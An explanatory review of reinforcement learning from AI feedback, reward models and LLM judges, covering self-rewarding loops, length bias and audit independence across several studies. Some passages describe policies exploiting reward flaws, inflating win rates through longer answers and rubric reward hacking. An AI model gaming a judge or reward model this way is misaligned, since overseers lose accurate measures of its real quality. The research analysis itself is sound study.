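# Reward models trained on AI feedback and the credibility of self-improvement research

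## How a model's judgment becomes a reward and a measure of progress

AI feedback is a preference, score or critique that a language model supplies in place of a human rater. Developers use it to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and often use it again to measure whether the training worked. Both uses rely on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two.

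An LLM first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially good at answering questions, so developers train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then, usually, on comparisons between answers. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. When humans make the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it typically takes tens of thousands of labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced part of that human work with a method they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model used about ten written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, while humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

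### From one choice to a reward model

Suppose a model has to explain why bread dough rises. Answer A is "Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas." Answer B adds a third sentence that repeats these two in other words.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) turned pairs of this kind into training labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their prompt gave the judge instructions, the context and both candidates, and ended where the judge had to name its preferred response. They took the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and rescaled them to sum to one. The order of the candidates can affect the judgment, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the result is a soft label of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, which carries more information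 than a label recording only that B won.

A label covers one pair. Training needs a score for any answer the model might write, including answers that nobody has compared, so developers fit a second network to the labels: the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links choices to scores. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of B beating A depends only on the difference:

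P(B beats A) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. The reward model's training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss to minimise as

−log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

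With a soft label, the loss is a weighted average of the losses for the two possible outcomes, with weight 0.6 on B being preferred and 0.4 on A. It is smallest when B scores about 0.405 above A, because σ(0.405) = 0.6. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

The fitted quality scores are those that best explain the labeller's choices, and the formula is the same for any labeller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as using an AI proxy for the probability that a human prefers one answer to another. How closely the proxy matches human judgment and how its bias affects later training are empirical questions.

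### From the reward model to a changed policy

The model in training is the policy, written π. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages that movement. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) warn in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without the penalty, a model can start producing gibberish that exploits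 flaws in the reward.

This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

In the dough example, if the reward model has learned the difference of 0.405, the odds of B over A rise by a factor of e^(0.405/β) at the optimum. With β = 1 the factor is 1.5. With β = 0.1, a value used in practice, it is about 58. A model that initially wrote the redundant sentence half the time would then produce B rather than A in about 98% of cases, even though the preference for B was only 60 to 40. Actual training runs move towards the optimum but stop short of it.

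Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising term that is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

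−log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest steps where the policy's implied ranking most strongly contradicts the label. Because the labels come from a judge, the judge's mistakes still affect the policy.

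### Four arrangements

The pipeline just described, which distills AI labels into a reward model, is the original form of RLAIF. Its weak point, as Lee and colleagues note, is that the reward model becomes stale. It learned from answers the initial policy wrote, and the policy's answers resemble those less as training continues.

Lee and colleagues' alternative is to have the judge score the quality of each answer directly during training, on a scale from 1 to 10. They average the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. This method avoids collecting labels and training a separate reward model, which can become outdated as the model being trained changes, but it requires a call to the judge for every answer in training.

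In a third arrangement, the judge scores the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the total weight of the desirable items that the answer meets and the undesirable items that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items, with negative weights counted as positive. Suppose the dough rubric gives 5 points for naming yeast as the source of the gas, 3 for mentioning gluten, and −2 for claiming that dough needs baking powder. An answer that names yeast but doesn't mention gluten or baking powder earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The judge answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one, which makes the reward easier to inspect. But a model may also have written the questions, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for which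 OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o generated 7 to 20 items per prompt from reference answers.

The fourth arrangement is self-rewarding, in which one model writes the answers and judges them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and a few thousand human-written examples. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a new prompt, then scored each from 0 to 5 using a judging prompt with five criteria worth one point each. The researchers averaged three such scores per answer and made the best and worst answers into a DPO pair, which they discarded if the two scores tied. The updated model wrote and judged the answers in the next round. They argue that a frozen reward model limits how good the policy can become, and that a judge that improves along with the policy might raise that limit. The drawback is that the standard for scoring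 answers changes from round to round.

### Measuring with a judge

Evaluation uses the same formats as training. A practical guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives sample prompts for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10 and for choosing between two answers. It also describes a version in which the judge sees a reference answer. The reference helps most on factual questions, where the judge may not know the answer. A judge without a reference is called reference-free and has to rely on its own knowledge.

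Pairwise choices can be summarized as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to a baseline model's. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind described in *RainbowPO* (2024), gives the model 805 fixed instructions and has a strong LLM such as GPT-4 compare each output with a reference model's. At 50%, the judge prefers each model equally often. The win rate depends as much on the baseline as on the model being tested. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, while Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used an instruction-tuned GPT-3, a much weaker baseline, so their percentages are not comparable. In their head-to-head tests, Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Human raters can also produce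 win rates, as they did for Lee and colleagues.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the infrastructure that made preference labels cheap also made evaluation scalable and later supplied rubric rewards. One judge can therefore end up both providing the training reward and measuring progress. To compare two systems over hundreds of prompts, a judge has to be right on average, but to steer training, it has to reproducibly rank slightly different answers to the same prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) draws this distinction and calls it an unvalidated assumption that a judge fit for comparing systems is also fit for steering training.

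### Who judges whom in a self-improvement loop

Self-improvement here means a loop that proposes changes to an AI system, scores them and keeps some. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the last. They allow help from teacher models, judges and reward models, so "self" means that the loop is automated, not that it uses no other models. The changes also need not be to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which one LLM repeatedly rewrites the instructions of an LLM judge of code quality and keeps whichever version scores best.

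Such studies have four roles to fill. The policy produces the outputs. The labeller supplies the preferences for training. The development judge is the judge or reward model whose scores steer the loop, whether by rewarding answers or by selecting which version to keep. The audit grader scores the claimed gain afterwards, in a measurement that played no part in the steering. Four of the studies above fill these roles quite differently:

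| Study | Policy | Labeller | Development judge | Audit grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main comparison | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 L | Reward model built on PaLM 2 XS | Human annotators |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | The policy itself | The policy itself; Claude 2 for choosing checkpoints | GPT-4, the researchers themselves, standard benchmarks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and other open models | GPT-4 or Claude | The labeller, through DPO | The labeller again, with the same prompt |
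| Mahmoud and colleagues, main runs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel |

One model, M, can also fill all four roles. M writes the two dough answers, along with thousands of other pairs, and labels them, favouring answers that end by repeating themselves. The developer trains M on those labels using DPO with three different settings, which gives three candidate versions. The original M scores samples from each, and the developer keeps the top scorer. The original M then compares the new version's answers with its own on 200 fresh questions and prefers the new version's on 140 of them, so the developer reports a win rate of 70%. M would give much the same figure whether the new answers explained more or only repeated themselves more often, even though the test is clean by the usual standard that no test question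 appeared in training.

When researchers use the same judge, or a related one, to both train and evaluate a policy, a reported gain is at least evidence that the policy has moved towards what that judge prefers and that the shift carries over to new prompts. That is enough for some studies. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model and one prompt for both labelling and evaluation, to minimise any mismatch between the two sets of preferences, and they say that their test measures how well a model adheres to the evaluator's preferences. A claim that the answers have improved also depends on the premise that training has not simply amplified the judge's errors.

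Fresh test questions do not establish that premise. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) set two conditions for an independent audit. The tasks must have played no role in selecting changes, and the grader must not share the development judge's systematic errors. A held-out benchmark graded by a judge from the same family as the development judge can meet the first condition but not the second. Using a judge from a different family does not guarantee independence either, because judges from separate families can share a bias. Chen and colleagues argue that measuring how much bias two graders share requires a third reference whose errors are unrelated to the development judge's bias, such as an executable test, an expert panel with measured agreement or a fixed set of labelled answers. Such a reference is often available in mathematics and programming but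 often unavailable for open-ended questions, where developers most need a model's judgment as the reward.

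## Training comparisons: what AI feedback delivers and at what cost

The simplest argument for AI feedback is its low cost. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an LLM could label preferences faster than human annotators and for less than a tenth of the cost. When developers use the labels to train a reward model, labelling ends before reinforcement learning begins, so they can afford a labeller much larger than the model in training.

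Low prices also allow judging on a scale that would be impractical with people. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University, a model wrote 35,000 answers per round and judged each one 11 times, making about 385,000 judgments. Bai and colleagues wanted to use AI feedback to shorten the wait between experiments. Changing the objective requires new data when the labels come from people, but a developer using AI feedback can edit the written principles and run the labeller again.

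Human labels are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators of a widely used summarisation dataset agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs. With their best prompt, the LLM matched the human choice on 78%. This comparison may favour the LLM, because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

Some researchers also hope that AI feedback can be better than human feedback. Yuan and colleagues argue that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback, and that a reward model trained on human preferences may never exceed human performance. It is hard to test whether AI feedback is better on open-ended questions, because people who can't tell which of two answers is better can't check the AI judge's choice.

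Developers of open models adopted AI labels quickly, and Sharma and colleagues cite Zephyr and Tülu 2, both from 2023, as examples. By 2025, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described AI feedback as a broad set of techniques that can replace or supplement human feedback, including on tasks without checkable answers. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points to new work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. Lee and colleagues found that mixing the two did not improve on human feedback alone, so a straightforward combination may not be enough.

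### When people judge the results

Constitutional AI left open the main question of how AI feedback compares with human feedback. Its final model did better than one trained only on example answers, but Lee and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues never tested the two kinds of feedback against each other.

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, starting both from the same supervised model. Human raters then ranked the outputs for the first two tasks and marked each response in the third as harmless or harmful.

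| Human ratings | Supervised baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The differences on these two tasks were not statistically significant, but the AI-feedback policy's lead on harmlessness was.

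The policies trained on human and AI feedback both wrote longer answers than the baseline, and length can sway human raters too. Both policies still beat the baseline on summaries and helpfulness after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction, and Lee and colleagues left that dataset out of the main comparison. The finding that AI feedback matches human feedback therefore covers only tasks on which both worked.

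The researchers also read the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes made up details, such as the age of a post's author. The policy trained on AI labels was sometimes less fluent, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had raised no such question. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

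Their next experiment used a much weaker labeller, PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy. It agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Yet raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller (p = 0.07 for the difference). One plausible explanation is that a reward model averages over many labels, so random mistakes partly cancel out, although a consistent bias would not. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake, which limits its use for predicting training results. Lee and colleagues did find that better-aligned labels produced a significantly better policy in a separate test, but that test compared only two policies.

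"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also tested having PaLM 2 XS score answers directly during training. On summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, and to a policy trained with a reward model built from the same labeller's preferences 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. The dialogue result is unusually good evidence of self-improvement, because the model's own judgments supplied the reward and people who had no part in the training preferred the trained version. However, it covers only one round of training on a small model.

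### A model that writes and judges

Yuan and colleagues ran several rounds of training and let the judge change along with the policy. They first trained Llama 2 70B to both answer and judge, using 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an earlier version of the model score human-written answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations that matched the human ranking. The resulting model, M1, agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 65.1% for a model trained without the judging examples.

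After that, the self-rewarding loop needed no new human labels. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts, and M1 wrote and judged the answers. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 pairs of these answers produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 pairs of its own produced M3.

GPT-4 scored the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. In a direct comparison of M2 and M3 on 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred M3 on 47.7% and M2 on 12.5%, and the rest were ties.

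The answers also grew longer, with average length on AlpacaEval rising from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. The last round added five percentage points to the win rate and 64% to the length. Yuan and colleagues say that length may be a factor in the results, but they report win rates without correcting for it.

Three of the researchers also compared each model's answers with the supervised baseline's on 50 prompts, without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. M3 won on 66% of prompts and lost on 18%, while M2 won on 56% and lost on 20%. This is good evidence that the researchers preferred both models' answers to the baseline's. It is much weaker evidence on whether M3 improved on M2, since M3 won on only five more prompts and nobody compared the two directly. The comparison also doesn't separate quality from length. GPT-4 rated M1 level with the baseline, while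 the researchers preferred the baseline on 46% of prompts and M1 on 28%, but with only 50 prompts, that disagreement could be chance.

Results on tests with reference answers did not improve comparably. The AlpacaEval win rate doubled between M1 and M3, but accuracy fell from 60.27% to 57.70% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and from 35.48% to 31.86% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with the skills these tests measure, which is reasonable, because a model can get better at conversation without getting better at arithmetic. They conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

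The judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly, from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3, but most of the total improvement had come earlier, from the examples based on human rankings. The test used human-written answers, so it doesn't measure how well M3 would judge the long answers it had learned to write.

### Correcting for length and training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* addresses two weaknesses of this loop, which never trains the judge directly and produces increasingly long answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller but more recent model. It wrote answers, judged them, and then, as a "meta-judge", compared pairs of its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. The researchers trained the model with DPO on the preferred answers in all four rounds, and also on the preferred judgments in the first two.

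To control length, the researchers changed how they chose preference pairs so that training would favor short answers as well as good ones. Suppose the answers to a prompt score between 3 and 5, and the setting that balances quality against length is 0.4. Answers scoring at least 4.2 count as about equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. Answers scoring 3.8 or less count as about equally bad, and the longest of them becomes the rejected answer.

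A GPT-4 judge scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, and the reported win rates are length-controlled, meaning statistically adjusted for differences in answer length. The rate rose from 22.92% for the original model to 39.44% after four rounds, while the average length barely changed, from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. Fine-tuning on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues raised the rate to 25.47%, and four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with length control raised it to 35.49%. Adding the meta-judge to those rounds gave 39.44%, so training the judge accounts for about four points of the 16.5-point gain.

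On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions also scored by a GPT-4 judge, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the advantage of training the judge is unclear there.

The self-rewarding baseline also shows how easily length alone can change an ordinary win rate. In its fourth round, the researchers tried several length-control settings. Going from no control to a setting of 0.3 cut the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters and lowered the ordinary win rate from 36.11% to 31.95%, but the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 34.68% to 35.83%. The version with shorter answers would look clearly worse if judged only by the ordinary win rate.

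The judge's measured improvement depends on whose judgments it is compared with. The researchers had the model rank its predecessor's answers and asked GPT-4 to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked answer to each prompt. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.80% for the original model to 64.50% after four rounds. When GPT-4 chose the pairs instead, agreement rose only from 55.95% to 57.44%. Agreement with human rankings started at 62.81%, peaked at 66.64% in the second round and ended at 62.96%. The researchers suggest that it fell in the later rounds because the model's own answers had become less similar to the human-written ones in the test. That may be right, but then the main evidence that the final judge is better on the answers it has to judge is its agreement with GPT-4. A GPT-4 judge also produced the headline win rate, and the study includes no human ratings of the answers.

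The meta-judge also developed biases. After one round of training, it almost always chose the judgment with the higher score, and the judge's scores drifted towards the maximum of 5.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the human-ranked starting examples. In their method, self-examining reinforcement learning (SERL), Qwen3-8B writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of wins. A judgment's reward is 1 if the preferred answer ranks higher overall than the rejected one, and −1 if it ranks lower.

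The second reward measures consistency. In the dough example from the previous section, a judge that always prefers the answer with the redundant last sentence would rank answers with perfect consistency and receive the full reward for every judgment. Rewarding consistency can reduce noise in the judge's decisions, but it does not discourage a bias that the judge applies every time. The reward still had a large effect on the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which was 52.37% for the original Qwen3-8B, 54.50% after training without this reward, and 59.90% after training with it.

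SERL controls length inside the reward. It counts a comparison only if the two answers are within 20% of each other in length, and it gives a shorter winner more credit than a longer one. For example, if the winner has 330 tokens and the loser 300, the win counts as 0.91. In summarisation training, outputs averaged around 600 tokens with this rule and rose above 1,000 without it. On AlpacaEval, average length fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017, so growing length can't explain the gain there. But summaries became 12% longer and stories 21% longer than the original model's, and the win rates for these tasks, about 62% against that model with GPT-4o as judge, were not length-controlled.

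Some of the other results are surprising enough to need a human check. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model had a 91% win rate over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing stories, and the untrained Qwen3-8B already had 81%. A model with 8 billion parameters may write better stories than Claude 3.5 Sonnet four times out of five, but the claim here depends entirely on GPT-4o's preferences.

Ou and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on Qwen3-8B, again without the human-ranked starting examples. Meta-rewarding reached 54.73%, a gain of about two points. Self-rewarding ended at 51.29%, slightly below the untrained model. The base model and training prompts also differed from those in the original studies, so this was not a replication. The results still suggest that a model's judgment of its own answers does not guarantee a gain, even on a test scored by another LLM.

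| Study | Judge that trained the model | Judge that scored it | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average answer length | Human rating of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself | GPT-4 | 9.94% → 20.44%, uncorrected | 1,092 → 2,552 | The researchers, on 50 prompts |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The model itself | GPT-4 | 22.92% → 39.44%, length-controlled | 1,899 → 2,003 | None reported |
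| Ou and colleagues | The model itself | AlpacaEval's LLM judge; GPT-4o for summaries and stories | 52.37% → 59.90%, length-controlled | 3,100 → 3,017 | None reported |

The win rates in different rows cannot be used to compare methods, because the starting models differ. Yuan and colleagues' starting figures are for M1, which had already been trained on the human-written examples.

### Copying the judge's answers instead

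When the judge is a stronger model than the policy, a developer has the simpler option of training the policy to imitate answers the judge writes. Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI feedback adds anything beyond this imitation. They separated three roles that a strong LLM can play. The teacher writes the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the critic labels the preference pairs, and the evaluator scores the finished model.

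Sharma and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset of user instructions with answers from GPT-3.5. They kept only the single-turn conversations, about 46,000, and also collected GPT-4 and Claude answers to the same instructions. In the AI-feedback pipeline, a base model first learned from the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, the critic compared one answer from the teacher with one from the partly trained model, and DPO then trained the model on the resulting preferences. In the simpler alternative, the base model learned from a teacher's answers to all the same prompts, with no preference step.

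Sharma and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, AI feedback raised the win rate of most base models by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback step added little or nothing. They found the same pattern with Claude. They concluded that the usual gains came almost entirely from using a critic stronger than the teacher, with GPT-4's labels making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers.

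They offer two explanations for why imitation did so well. One is that the student's own samples contained too few excellent answers for preference labels to reinforce. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Each method received 500,000 samples, and imitation earned the higher average reward even though the preference labels were perfectly accurate.

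The other explanation is that some base models respond better to preference training. Llama 7B's win rate was 47.6% when it was trained on preferences between Mistral 7B's answers, and 45.0% when it was trained on preferences between its own. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. The base model affected the win rate far more than which model had written the answers.

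The result also complicates the argument that AI feedback saves money. AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, but Sharma and colleagues note that comparing two answers may cost more than writing one, because the judge has to read the instruction and both candidates. A developer with access to GPT-4 might therefore pay more for preferences without getting a better model. They warn against extending this conclusion to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise an excellent answer than to write one, so labelling preferences may be a much better use of their time.

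Using the critic as the evaluator, with the same prompt, should have favoured AI feedback, because DPO trained the policy on the same preferences that the test would apply. Imitation kept up anyway, which makes the negative result more convincing. But this setup may also have favoured imitation, since a model that imitates GPT-4 will sound like GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored it. The experiments can't show which method a neutral evaluator would prefer, because the critic and evaluator were the same in every comparison in the main experiments.

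Other studies suggest that this result does not apply to all AI feedback. Lee and colleagues improved a policy using feedback from the same model, so there was no stronger teacher to copy, and human raters confirmed the gain. In the meta-rewarding and SERL experiments, the critic was also no stronger than the policy and the evaluator was a different model, but the evidence for the gains comes from LLM judges. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback could work well when the comparisons include good enough answers and the labels are accurate, and they see uses for it beyond instruction following, such as safety training. Their result suggests a useful control for any study whose judge is stronger than its policy, which is to fine-tune on the judge's own answers and see how much of the gain remains.

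### From a better score to a better answer

Meta-rewarding and its self-rewarding baseline had the same starting model, prompts and evaluator, and both controlled length, so the four-point difference on AlpacaEval is reasonable evidence that training the judge helped raise the win rate. Similarly, the difference between SERL's scores with and without its consistency reward is reasonable evidence of that reward's effect.

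Using one evaluator for both versions removes the evaluator's biases from the comparison only if both versions benefit from them equally. If one training method produces more of what the evaluator overrates, part of its lead comes from the evaluator's bias, even if the researchers matched the data carefully. Methods that train on a judge's preferences are especially likely to do this, because they reinforce whatever the judge rates highly.

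Ou and colleagues checked their evaluator by repeating the summary comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o. The results were similar, which the researchers took as evidence of consistency. But both models come from OpenAI, so their agreement does little to rule out a shared preference. Human raters would provide a more independent check, particularly if they compared answers of similar length. The human evaluation by Yuan and colleagues used 50 prompts, with three comparisons per prompt and three raters per comparison, for a total of 450 judgments, while a single round of meta-rewarding used about 385,000 judgments from the model.

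## Judging experiments: length, order and format

When a judge picks the longer of two summaries, the reason may be the length itself or the extra information. Judging experiments separate these explanations by keeping an answer's content fixed, changing one surface feature and counting how often the verdict changes.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some pairs contained the same answer twice, to test for order bias. Others paired an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, or plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the version with the feature being tested, minus the share on which it picks the other version. If a judge picks the longer answer on 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter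 one on 10, and calls the remaining 10 ties, its length bias is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

This design needs no human labels, because the experimenter knows the right verdict in advance as long as the two versions are equally good. If the expanded answer explains something more clearly, preferring it isn't a bias.

Other researchers look for length effects in answers that models wrote normally. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. The sample is far larger than Soumik's, but the result could reflect either a slight preference for length or the longer answers being slightly better.

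### Training on length alone

Answers grow longer in self-rewarding training and also when the reward model learns from human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from training depends on anything besides length. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; Stack, in which upvotes ranked answers to technical questions; and RLCD, in which a model was instructed to write both the better and the worse replies.

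For each dataset, they trained a Llama 7B policy with a learned reward model and another with a reward based only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Each answer's score depended only on its length relative to a target, L. For WebGPT, L was 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5 and a 156-token answer scored 1. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. As a control, the researchers also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

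| Win rate against the starting model (average tokens) | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (starting model: 100 tokens) | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack (203 tokens) | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD (59 tokens) | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. This is a serious problem for the learned reward models, which were supposed to capture what people value in an answer.

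The annotators did not judge answers by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this. Repetitive text would take the policy far from the starting model, so the penalty may have pushed it to write more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy wrote longer answers, but its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

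Among outputs of similar length, grouped into ranges 20 tokens wide, about 2% of the increase in learned reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The bias toward longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in the data. On WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned most examples poorly, and that in most of the examples they learned easily, the longer answer was the preferred one.

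Balancing the data by length had mixed effects. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat the ordinary policy on 57% of prompts. A reward model can therefore learn a better signal than length, at least on some data.

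None of these labels came from an LLM judge comparing two answers. The experiments show how much length bias a reward model can add when its training labels contain only a little. If an LLM judge that favors longer answers supplies the labels, both the judge and the reward model can add length bias.

### Removing length from the win rate

An evaluation can also favor longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a one-line instruction could change a model's score on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% by definition when the test compares its answers with its own. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its normal answers to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

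Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. For a fixed baseline, it fits the judge's preferences with this formula:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length on a given instruction, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. γ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ describes how much that difficulty matters for the model being tested. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect.

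Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, its answer is 500 characters longer than the baseline's, and s is also 500. Without the instruction term, the predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%, since tanh(1) is about 0.76. Setting the length difference to zero leaves σ(−0.4), or 40%. The judge preferred this model's answers, but under the formula the whole lead comes from length. The published score averages these corrected predictions over all instructions.

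The regression can estimate φ because the length difference varies between instructions. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is unusually long, φ is positive.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was told to be verbose or concise. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models that had been through preference training lost places.

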